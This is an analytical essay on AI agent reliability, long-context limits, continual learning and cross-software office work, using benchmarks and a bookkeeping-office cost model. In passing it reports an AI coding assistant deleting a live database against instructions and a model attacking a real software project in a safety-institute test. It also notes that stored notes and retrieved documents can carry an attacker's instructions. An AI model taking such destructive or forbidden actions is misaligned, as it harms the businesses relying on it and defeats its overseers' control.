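From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. Calibration probably rose only because accuracy did. An agent that reported 100% confidence on every question would have a calibration score and a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash had 79% accuracy, a calibration score of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.80, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes.

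GPT-5.5 did better. It scored 0.88 for calibration on GAIA with an accuracy of only 63%, and an agent that was always certain couldn't be that well calibrated at that accuracy. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives it a discrimination score of 0.72 on the airline tasks, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Underconfidence does a business less harm than overconfidence because it leads to unnecessary checks instead of missed failures.

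Agents also broke the rules far less often. Claude 3 Haiku violated at least one rule on 64% of airline tasks, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The violations that still happened were only slightly less severe, with the average falling from 0.7 to 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a severe one as 1.

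### Whether progress has really been slow

The overall score depends heavily on how Rabanser and colleagues built it. The consistency metric gives the maximum score for failing every time, so a weak agent can do well. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the same outcome consistency, 0.84. Yet Haiku would answer about 8% of the questions correctly twice in a row, and Gemini about 74%, which a business would consider a very large improvement.

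Predictability has nearly the opposite problem, because greater accuracy often improves the Brier score automatically, as the always-certain agent shows. Yet Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, that they designed the metrics so that greater accuracy wouldn't automatically bring greater reliability. About four-fifths of the rise in the overall score between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash came from predictability. Without the automatic improvement, that rise would have been smaller still.

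The separate metrics are more informative than the total, because one flaw understates progress, the other overstates it, and the equal weights have no special justification. Rabanser and colleagues say much the same, and advise businesses to look at whichever metrics matter for their own use.

The evidence is also narrow. The study used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and another might have made the same models more consistent, for instance by fixing the order of the steps. With 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score. Benchmark errors can also make an agent look unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 on the original airline tasks and 0.81 on the corrected set. The team also had to fix an early formula that scored any task with mixed results as zero, and a problem that let some agents find GAIA's answers in a file or on the web. The results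 here include those fixes, but they predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

Even if the scores are right and reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, it may not be improving slowly. From the oldest model to the newest, the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 shrank from 0.31 to 0.15 in 26 months. A straight line through those two points reaches 1 around the middle of 2028. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar projection but don't believe it, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. On that assumption, the gap would halve about every two years and shrink to a tenth of its present size by about 2033. Two models are far too few to establish a trend, and the forecast depends more on the choice of curve than on the data.

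A more basic objection is that agents will become reliable as models become more capable, so developers should keep improving capability and ignore the other metrics. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only as accuracy approaches 100%, and current agents are far from that. When two agents are equally accurate, a business can build safeguards around one that fails on a known set of tasks, but not around one that fails at random. They add that agents will stay far from perfect for the foreseeable future because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This second argument is a weak guide to deployment, because a harder benchmark doesn't make a business's own tasks, such as handling refunds, any harder.

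In their post, the Princeton researchers say that for high-stakes work without supervision, reliability stops mattering once accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there. That range fits the office's $50,000 job, which needed about 99.9% accuracy, but the $1,000 job needed only 95%. At 99% accuracy, two runs can disagree on at most 2% of jobs, and for these jobs the office could absorb the failures. The objection is therefore mostly right when mistakes are cheap, but mostly wrong when they are expensive.

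### Handing over only the doubtful jobs

An agent that recognizes its own failures can be useful long before it stops failing, because it can finish the jobs it is sure of and pass the rest to a person.

Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 jobs right, and the scaffold escalates the 200 jobs the agent is least confident about. For the other 800 to be 99% right, only eight of them can be failures. The escalated jobs must then include the other 92 failures, along with 108 successes, so the agent has to flag 92% of its failures while flagging only 12% of its successes.

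This requires a discrimination score of at least 0.90, and that is if the confidence scores do nothing except sort jobs into two piles. If the scores for good and bad work follow two bell curves of equal width, it requires about 0.97. The second assumption gives these results for an agent that is right 90% of the time:

| Discrimination | Success on unattended jobs after escalating 20% | Share to escalate for 99% success |
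|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 90.5% | practically all |
| 0.75 | 93.7% | 96% |
| 0.80 | 94.7% | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97.0% | 48% |
| 0.966 | 99.0% | 20% |

The 15 agents on Princeton's dashboard score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scores lowest. With an agent that scores 0.75, the bookkeeping office would have to escalate nearly everything to reach 99%.

At the office's prices, and if each missed failure causes a $1,000 loss, the agent that catches 92 failures costs about $22 a job, slightly less than the $26 for reviewing every job. An agent that also escalates 20% of its jobs but has a discrimination of 0.75 costs about $66 a job, more than the $60 the office would pay the bookkeeper to do the work by hand.

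Good calibration would make it easier to choose the cut-off. For the $1,000 job, skipping the review was cheaper when the agent's chance of success was above 98.6%. If the agent's stated confidence were accurate, the office could escalate every such job with a stated confidence below that number. If the agent ranks its work well but reports the wrong percentages, the office has to find the cut-off by checking a sample of finished jobs at each level of confidence.

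Asking the agent may not be the best way to find its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues did so because they consider the alternatives, such as a second model as judge or a predictor trained on past runs, impractical for typical users. But some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already have a second model score each answer, and a company with thousands of finished jobs could train a predictor on them. A business that used these methods might therefore get higher scores than those on the dashboard.

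A business could also run each job twice and escalate it when the results differ. This works well if the agent fails at random, but not at all if it makes the same mistake both times. Today's agents seem too consistent for this to help much. GPT-5.5 is right on 63% of GAIA questions overall, and on about 67% of those where both runs succeed or both fail. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figure rises from 79% to 82%. The real gain would be somewhat larger, because two wrong answers can also differ from each other. Consistency lets a business learn which kinds of job an agent can't do, but it also makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch by repeating the job.

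### Rare failures that cost a great deal

A few failures can cost more than all the rest combined, but the discussion so far has treated failures as much alike. Rabanser and colleagues cite a programming assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. At the bookkeeping office, the agent saves $55 a job. If one job in 1,000 led to a $50,000 loss, those losses alone would average $50 a job, nearly all of the saving.

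Failures this rare are hard to find by testing, because ruling them out takes thousands of jobs. The Princeton study has 130 ordinary airline runs for each model. Even if every run were independent and none contained a severe violation, the true rate could still be 2%. Newer and more capable models can also fail severely. In a July 2026 test run by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

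Confidence scores are also a poor defense here, since an agent may assign high confidence to deleting the database as the right step. A scaffold that denies the agent permission to delete anything prevents that loss without anyone having to estimate how often the agent would have tried.

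## Long context, memory and learning on the job

Even a careful and consistent agent can fail because it has lost track of something it read 200 steps earlier. When the job ends, the scaffold discards the prompt, which holds all the model's information about the job, so the agent starts the next one without any experience from the last. Longer context windows and better notes help agents complete long jobs, but forecasters disagree about whether they can also replace the months of experience that make an employee useful.

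### How a model uses its context window

A language model reads its prompt through a mechanism known as attention. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives each of those tokens a relevance score s. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

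The model multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the sum to predict the next token. When the refund agent is about to fill in an amount, the "$40" in the order record should get most of the weight.

The irrelevant tokens also get some weight, and it adds up. If one relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of the others, it receives 96% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 18% in a prompt of 100,000 and 2% in a prompt of a million. Real models compute many sets of scores in parallel and can learn to produce larger gaps between scores, so the relevant token probably loses less weight than this. But each token added to the prompt still takes some weight away from it.

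Attention is also why longer prompts cost more. Comparing each token with all the earlier ones takes about n²/2 comparisons for n tokens, so doubling the length quadruples this part of the work. The provider also has to keep the keys and values in memory. Dwarkesh Patel says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, needs 320 kilobytes per token, or 320 gigabytes for a prompt of a million tokens. Newer designs need less memory. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) notes that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, uses linear attention in part of its network. Linear attention compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size, which saves memory but can't keep every detail.

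Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a context window of a million tokens, but the model may work well only on much shorter text. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that performance can degrade when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it on long ones. Training on longer text doesn't fully solve the problem. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports experiments in which performance leveled off or began to fall once the training window was 15 to 32 times as long as the average test item.

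### How much performance falls with length

In early tests of long context, models had to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long document, and the question often used nearly the same words as the sentence. In 2025 Modarressi and colleagues made the task harder with NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching". In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden, because the question and the sentence share no useful words.

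Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that all became less reliable as the input grew. Chroma kept task difficulty constant and changed only the length, according to Seven Mental's summary of the study, also titled *Context Rot*. When a question had little in common with the hidden sentence that answered it, models could still match the two in a short text but often failed in a long one.

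Newer models can handle far longer inputs, though their scores still fall as the input gets longer. The table combines NoLiMa results for two small models, from *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), with GraphWalks results from Anthropic's system card, as reported by Agentpedia. In GraphWalks, the prompt lists thousands of links between points, and the model has to find every point a given number of links from a starting point.

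| Test | Model | Score on shorter input | Score on longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa | Qwen3-4B | 31 at 4,000 tokens | 4 at 32,000 tokens |
| NoLiMa | Qwen2.5-7B | 37 at 4,000 tokens | 17 at 32,000 tokens |
| GraphWalks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86 at 256,000 tokens | 68 at 1 million tokens |
| GraphWalks | Claude Mythos 5 | 91 at 256,000 tokens | 79 at 1 million tokens |

Cheap models can be much worse at handling long contexts than their other scores suggest. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can pick out one of several similar passages in a long conversation, OpenAI's Sol scored 91.5% in mid-2026 and its budget model Luna scored 41.3%, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*. A business that switches to a budget model to save money may get worse results mainly on its longest jobs.

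Finding a passage is also the easiest use of a long context. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on two other abilities that agents need, with inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. State tracking means working out how things stand after many changes, such as how many coins are in each pile after hundreds of additions and swaps. Pattern learning means inferring a rule or a preference from many examples, such as how a particular person ranks research papers.

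At that length, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the other leading models tested had nearly perfect recall. Yet on three of the state-tracking tasks, these models often did no better than a simple guessing strategy. Many also barely beat such strategies at pattern learning. Among models tested at several lengths, scores on the new tasks fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Pattern-learning scores should rise with length, because a longer input contains more examples to learn from.

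The state-tracking results probably understate what a working agent can do. Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code, whereas an agent could write a short program to count the coins. Some of the thinking models also ran out of their token limit before answering. But an agent can't easily write a program to track what a customer has agreed to over forty emails, and code wouldn't have helped much with learning someone's preferences.

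Agents fail more often on long jobs partly because of the number of steps, and a perfect context window wouldn't fix that part. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates the effect of step count from that of context by running agents with their full history, with a compressed history, and with irrelevant padding added. Each doubling of the number of steps divided the odds of success by about 1.6 with the full history and by 2.0 with the compressed one. At those rates, an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-step tasks would succeed on 61% of 32-step tasks with its full history and 36% with a compressed one. Padding lowered the success rate but didn't make it fall any faster as steps increased.

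*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) reports a similar pattern in logic problems that fit easily within the context window. GPT-5.5's accuracy held up on chains of up to 16 deductions and then declined, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell sharply between 14 and 16. A ten-million-token window is therefore probably not the improvement that would make very long jobs feasible.

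### Four ways to manage a long job, and what each loses

The most common remedy is to summarize the job so far, which developers call compaction. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested the standard version at NVIDIA in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*. When the prompt fills 80% of its budget, the scaffold has the model summarize the history. It then keeps only the original instructions, the summary and the ten most recent events, so the agent loses any earlier details that the summary leaves out.

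They compared this with letting the model decide when to compact and which events to replace. The scaffold archives the originals so that the model can retrieve them. On 90 questions about US government finances, with a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 21% to 56%. The gains shrank as the budget grew, and other models benefited less. Claude Opus 5.5 compacted in only 4% of tasks, and when the scaffold warned that space was running out, it usually stopped working and answered. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compacted too early unless told to wait, which lowered their scores by about eight points at larger budgets. The small budgets imitated much longer jobs, so the results may not carry over exactly. But the results suggest that developers could get much more out of today's context windows by training models to manage them.

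An agent can also write notes to a file and read them back. The notes stay intact however many times the agent's context is summarized, and the agent can reuse them in later jobs. But it loses anything that didn't seem important when it was writing, and it may later rely on an outdated note. Anthropic says that Fable 5 works better when it uses its own notes. That would be an advance on the open-weight models that Khanal and colleagues tested, none of which did better on long tasks when given a scratchpad.

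Retrieval leaves most of the material outside the prompt. The scaffold splits documents into chunks, scores each chunk for similarity to the question at hand, and inserts only the best matches. In *UNREAL* (2026), models that read a selection in this way did better than models that read everything. The drawback is that a relevant chunk may not resemble the question, as in the Dresden example, and the agent then has no sign that anything is missing. Wrong matches do harm too. They lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages, presumably because they look relevant. (Saved notes and retrieved documents can also carry an attacker's instructions into later jobs.)

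An agent can pass a subtask to a fresh agent, which starts with an empty history and returns a short answer. This keeps the main prompt small, but the fresh agent has only the information in its instructions, and the main agent receives only the short answer. Suppose four agents each read a different three months of a shop's complaints and report the three most common. A complaint that ranks fourth every time never reaches the main agent, even if it is the most common over the whole year. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a comparable failure, in which a small model trained to manage its context lost track of the most common words in a long text because of how it combined partial results. Dividing the work can still be worthwhile, since the same model matched GPT-5.4 on a different test when documents were longer than 40,000 tokens.

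### How one missing line ruins a payment

Suppose the bookkeeping office asks its agent to reconcile a supplier's account and pay whatever is outstanding. At step 14, the agent reads an email from the warehouse saying that the chairs on invoice 2207 arrived broken and that nobody should pay for them until the supplier sends a credit note. At step 160, the prompt reaches 80% of its allowed length, and the model writes a summary. It records that it has read the correspondence and matched 131 of 140 invoices, and that nine remain unpaid, including 2207, but it leaves out the instruction to wait for the credit note.

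The summary is accurate, but it omits the warehouse's request. At step 190 the agent pays all nine invoices, including $1,000 for the broken chairs. Invoice 2207 was genuine and unpaid, and the totals now balance. If the office asks, the agent will probably say it is very confident, because nothing left in the prompt suggests a problem. An archive of the original emails wouldn't help unless the agent had a reason to check it.

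Small losses of this kind add up over a long job. If each summary preserves any given constraint 98% of the time, and a job has ten constraints and five summaries, all ten constraints survive in only 36% of jobs. To keep all ten in 95% of jobs, a summary could drop a given constraint only about once in 1,000 times. Patel described a case in 2025 in which Claude Code would undo a hard-won optimization after a compaction because the summary didn't explain the reason for it.

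A better scaffold can prevent some of these failures. The agent could add the warehouse's request to a list that summaries cannot change, or put a hold on invoice 2207 in the payment system. Either way, it has to recognize at step 14 that the request will matter at step 190.

### What an employee learns in six months

Even an agent that retained every detail during a job would lose them all afterwards. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience on the job, without a new training run by the developer. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, counts changes to either the model's parameters (weights) or what the scaffold stores, such as notes and saved skills, as continual learning.

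Suppose the office's agent fails on 10% of accounts, always because of one of 20 local quirks that nobody has written down. For example, one supplier bills in euros without saying so, and another sends every December invoice twice. Each quirk affects one account in 200, the office handles 100 accounts a month, and a reviewer corrects every failure. A bookkeeper who never repeated a corrected mistake would start with the same 10% failure rate but reach 1.4% after about four months and 0.5% after six. At 1.4%, the office could stop reviewing the $1,000 job. An agent that can't learn would still fail on 10% of accounts years later, and the office would still be paying someone to correct the same 20 mistakes.

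These quirks would fit on a page of notes, so this agent can learn them without new weights. A film editor's sense of when a joke has gone on too long is much harder to write down. Much of the dispute about continual learning is about how much of a job's value comes from knowledge that fits in notes and how much comes from judgment like the editor's.

### Patel's argument and the replies

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), Patel argued that the lack of continual learning was a major reason why large companies weren't using language models to transform their work. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips, and rated the models five out of ten. The models didn't improve, as a human editor who started at that level would have. Patel compared giving a model written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away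 after one mistake and handing notes to the next, when no set of notes would let a beginner play well on the first try. He gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and predicted that if progress stopped, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied in the newsletter Interconnects that this was "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thought hardly anyone had given a model all the relevant material from their job. The newsletter's entire text came to about 500,000 tokens, which would already fit in some context windows. Lambert expected better context management in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

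Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, thought reinforcement learning on feedback from the job could resemble human learning. Current models learn too little from each example and are too poor at judging their own work, but Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle for most useful tasks, since agents were more often limited by confusion or by being bad at taking actions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, agreed with much of Patel's diagnosis but expected the problem to be solved by the end of 2028, because AI would be speeding up AI research by then.

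One argument for long context is that if employees need six months to become productive, a model might keep those six months in its context window. Patel objected in June 2026 that the memory needed keeps growing with experience, and that people learn by compressing what they have seen into general lessons. A rough calculation supports his point about memory. Six months is about 1,000 working hours. At 10,000 tokens an hour, roughly the pace of speech, that is ten million tokens, which is ten times Fable 5's window and would need 3.2 terabytes at Llama 3's memory use per token. Patel puts an hour of video at a million tokens, so a video editor's six months could come to a billion.

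More efficient models may overcome the memory problem, and a good selection from a six-month record would be much shorter than the full record. The LEAPS results are a more serious problem for relying on long context. A model that learned preferences from its context should improve as examples accumulate, but the models Yen and colleagues tested generally got worse at long context lengths. Those models are already a generation old, though, and some improved at moderate lengths.

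Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Amodei was more hopeful. In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, though he expected early versions in 2026.

By late 2026, Patel had shortened his forecast but kept much of his diagnosis. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he thinks AI systems will soon be doing AI research. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that missing learning abilities make current models less productive, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". This is close to what Kokotajlo told him in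 2025. His shorter forecast therefore depends on automated research finding a solution, rather than on evidence that models have begun to learn on the job.

I expect notes and retrieval to supply most of what a refund or bookkeeping agent needs to learn, since that is largely facts and policies.

The limit matters more for permanent roles that depend on taste or reading people, where a business wants the agent to be better in its second year than its first.

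### Updating the weights on the job

A developer could train a model on its own work to give it skills that notes can't convey. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, as it learned first to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. One method that rewrote only the prompt raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only a form of self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting points. It trains the model on new material while pulling its answers toward those of its previous version.

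The distillation methods were stable, but they struggled to replace outdated facts when tested on facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Reinforcement learning adapted best, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward. On chains of agent tasks, both a playbook of notes and ordinary fine-tuning beat the unmodified model at every chain length, which gives some support to Lambert's side.

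In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote invented facts into Qwen3 models one at a time. Whether a model retained an early fact depended on the data used for later updates, regardless of the training method. Even when a model no longer produced a fact, the probabilities it gave to possible answers still showed traces of it, so some of the forgetting may be reversible.

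Charlie O'Neill said in a September 2026 conversation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*) that fine-tuning and distillation both lead to catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates, according to 张's Chinese report on it, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more but adds little new knowledge. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that training on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) cites earlier work in which forgetting increased with model size, so larger models may forget more than the small ones in these experiments.

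Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so he has a stake in the claim.

Some products already update their weights from use. O'Neill's example was Composer, a model that the programming company Cursor updates every five hours if the new version scores better on internal tests. But every customer shares that model. Learning one company's habits could require separate weights for each company, which is expensive because providers save money by serving thousands of requests at once from the same weights. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a single user with private weights might pay over 100 times as much for computing.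 Even a tenfold increase would raise the bookkeeping office's cost per account from $5 to $50. Using the agent with review would then cost more than the bookkeeper, and using it unattended on the $1,000 job would require a success rate above 99.1%. Large companies could send enough requests to fill the capacity themselves. For everyone else, small add-on sets of weights might make private models affordable, if the add-ons can hold enough of what the agent learns.

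An agent that keeps changing also needs repeated testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this costs more than the computing, because every benchmark report, security review and integration test applies to one fixed set of weights. The office needed 59 successes in a row to be confident of a 95% success rate, which costs $885 at $15 per check. Repeating the test after weekly updates would cost about $46,000 a year, and after updates every five hours about $1.6 million. Automatic tests are cheaper, but they can miss rare and expensive failures.

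*RADE* (2026) suggests reducing the problem by keeping different kinds of learning separate. A customer's preferences can go into memory that changes daily and a revised policy into a document store, while the model's weights change rarely and only after testing. This would suit the refund shop well but do less for Patel's video editor, whose most valuable learning would have to wait for the infrequent weight updates.

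### A result that would show the limit has given way

A convincing trial would give three copies of an agent the same office's work for six months. The first would start each job with no memory of earlier ones, the second would keep notes, and the third would have its weights updated from the reviewer's corrections. In month seven, all three would handle the same 100 new accounts. If the 20 quirks were the only source of failure, the copy without memory would fail about ten times, and a copy that had learned as well as the bookkeeper would fail at most once or twice. If the copy with notes succeeded, that would support Lambert. Testing Patel's claim about skills would require a job such as video editing, with experienced editors grading the work without knowing which copy or human trainee had produced it.

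The trial would also have to measure forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses backward transfer, which is

average of (score on a task at the end − score on it just after learning it)

over all the tasks but the last. A value near zero after several hundred updates, on a model as large as the ones businesses use, would contradict O'Neill's account of where current methods break down. The cost per job would have to stay low enough for the agent to remain worth using.

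LEAPS could provide an earlier sign. If a new model's pattern-learning scores kept rising as its context grew from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, the model would be learning from the longer record, and keeping months of experience in the context window would become much more plausible.

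## Working across different software and fields

Companies keep information in many separate programs, so even an agent with a perfect memory has to find and combine it. Cross-domain integration means completing one job that requires several programs, kinds of knowledge and sources of data. An agent can use each program well and still fail at the job because it doesn't notice that a fact in one place changes what it should do in another.

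Closing a company's monthly accounts is a typical example. To work out November's profit for a small firm that sells and services coffee machines, a bookkeeper has to download the bank statement from the bank's website, match it to the sales in the accounting program, add wages from a payroll company, value the stock from the warehouse's spreadsheet, and email a manager about any unexplained payments. Suppose one customer paid $12,000 on November 1. The contract, a PDF in a shared folder, shows that the payment covers a year of servicing, so only $1,000 of it counts as November revenue. An agent that handles the accounting program perfectly but never opens the contract will overstate November revenue by $11,000, even though the totals still balance.

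### Two routes into a program

An agent can use a program through its application programming interface (API), the set of requests that the program accepts from other software. The scaffold might request November's transactions and get back a list of dates and amounts. Someone has to write the code that connects the scaffold to the program. If 20 agent products each needed their own connection to each of 500 programs, that would take 10,000 pieces of code. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024, cuts this to about 520, one for each product and one for each program. For each program, somebody supplies a small server that lists the tools in a common format, with their names, descriptions and inputs. Any scaffold that follows the protocol can put that list in the model's prompt and forward the model's tool calls to the server.

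An agent can instead operate software through the screen. The scaffold takes a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as text to type or the coordinates of a point to click. The scaffold carries out the action and takes another screenshot. This works with nearly any program a person can use, including an old stock system that has no API, but it takes many more steps. Suppose that fetching a statement takes either one API call or 40 clicks and keystrokes, and that the agent makes an error that it doesn't fix on 1% of steps. It would then succeed 99% of the time through the API and 67% of the time through the screen.

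An agent may be unable to use either a bank's API or its website. The bank might not offer an API to small customers, and its website might send a login code to the business owner's phone. Partial access is more dangerous because the agent may not notice that data is missing. Many APIs return long lists one page at a time, so an agent that requests November's 130 transactions may receive only the first 100 and reconcile the accounts against those.

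Software updates can also change layouts, so the button that posts an entry may appear where the button that saves a draft used to be. A model that reads the labels will usually still click the right button, but a wrong click often produces no error message, whereas a call to an outdated API usually does.

Neither route helps with unwritten rules. The coffee firm may count one courier's charges as part of the cost of its stock because an auditor asked for that two years ago, but the accounting program accepts the entry whether or not it follows that rule.

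### How well agents operate a screen

OSWorld-Verified tests how well agents operate software through the screen, using 369 tasks on a live Ubuntu desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People complete 72.4% of them, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% using only images of the screen, without writing code or reading a text description of the screen. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists the best system of any kind at 90.2%.

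OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists GPT-5.5 at 46.7% with up to 150 steps per task. The official board hasn't changed since June, according to Yutori, but developers have since reported higher scores under their own settings. Steel, which collects these reports, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when only fully completed tasks count. Anthropic allowed up to 500 steps and modified the tasks and the grading, so these scores aren't directly comparable with official ones. GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% with partial credit but took roughly 40 minutes per task, which would be acceptable for overnight accounting work but too slow for helping a customer on the phone.

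Screen work can also be expensive. Sai, an agent from Simular, scored 73.0% with partial credit and 28.25% without it, at $15.70 per task. At that price, the bookkeeping office would need a success rate of 51% before reviewed use cost less than the bookkeeper, compared with 33% for the $5 agent.

### Tests of professional work

Most tests of office work give an agent some files and an assignment, then grade what it hands in. Mercor, which also sells training tasks to AI developers, collects results from many of these tests in *APEX Benchmarks*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a deliberately difficult test from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Snorkel AI publishes scores for MBABench 2.0, a test of spreadsheet modeling. Anthropic reports Claude Fable 5.2's scores on the Remote Labor Index and on *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the programming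 company Cognition launched in October 2026.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Best score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single assignments from 44 occupations | 88.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and legal tasks across several programs | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| APEX-Accounting | Tasks across accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs | 71.5% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
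| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a project's maintainer would merge | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Harvey LAB | Finished legal work, such as memos and marked-up contracts | 27.4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| GDPx | Hard tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| MBABench 2.0 | Financial models in spreadsheets | 15.8% (OpenAI's Astra) |

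APEX-Agents scatters information much as the monthly close does. Professionals spent five to ten days building each of its 33 simulated projects, then wrote 480 tasks based on the project files, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. A language model grades the results against the experts' rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain. The leaderboard uses 240 tasks with three attempts at each, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*.

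*APEX-Agents* (Hsia, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 24.0% in January. Models have clearly improved since then, but the test has changed too. In September Mercor (2026) revised the instructions, tools and grading so that noncommittal answers no longer earn credit. An agent that lists possible treatments of the $12,000 payment now has to choose one. Stricter grading should lower scores, while clearer instructions should raise them, so it is hard to say how much of the rise in scores comes from better models.

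The Remote Labor Index tests agents on larger jobs. Its 240 projects come from 23 freelance fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The average project is about 25 hours of work worth about $580. The fields include architecture, animation and audio, which often depend on specialist programs. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the score as the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs, which helped develop the test, reports 94.4% agreement. The best agent scored 2.5% when the leaderboard launched.

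Scores can differ widely within one field. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9% on the legal tasks in APEX-Agents, yet no model on Mercor's list exceeds 27.4% on Harvey LAB. Differences in how much searching the tasks require and how strictly they are graded probably explain much of the gap. Artificial Analysis (2026) built 91 tasks around thousands of disorganized files and conflicting demands from colleagues. In June, Claude Fable 5 met more of the individual criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

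Even difficult tests leave out part of a job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* adds that such benchmarks miss what happens between tasks, such as meetings and building trust with clients. For the monthly close, that would include persuading a busy warehouse manager to explain the missing stock.

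### Partial credit and finished work

A score that awards partial credit can greatly overstate how often an agent finishes a job. If a job has m requirements and the agent meets each one independently with probability s, it meets them all with probability

p = s^m

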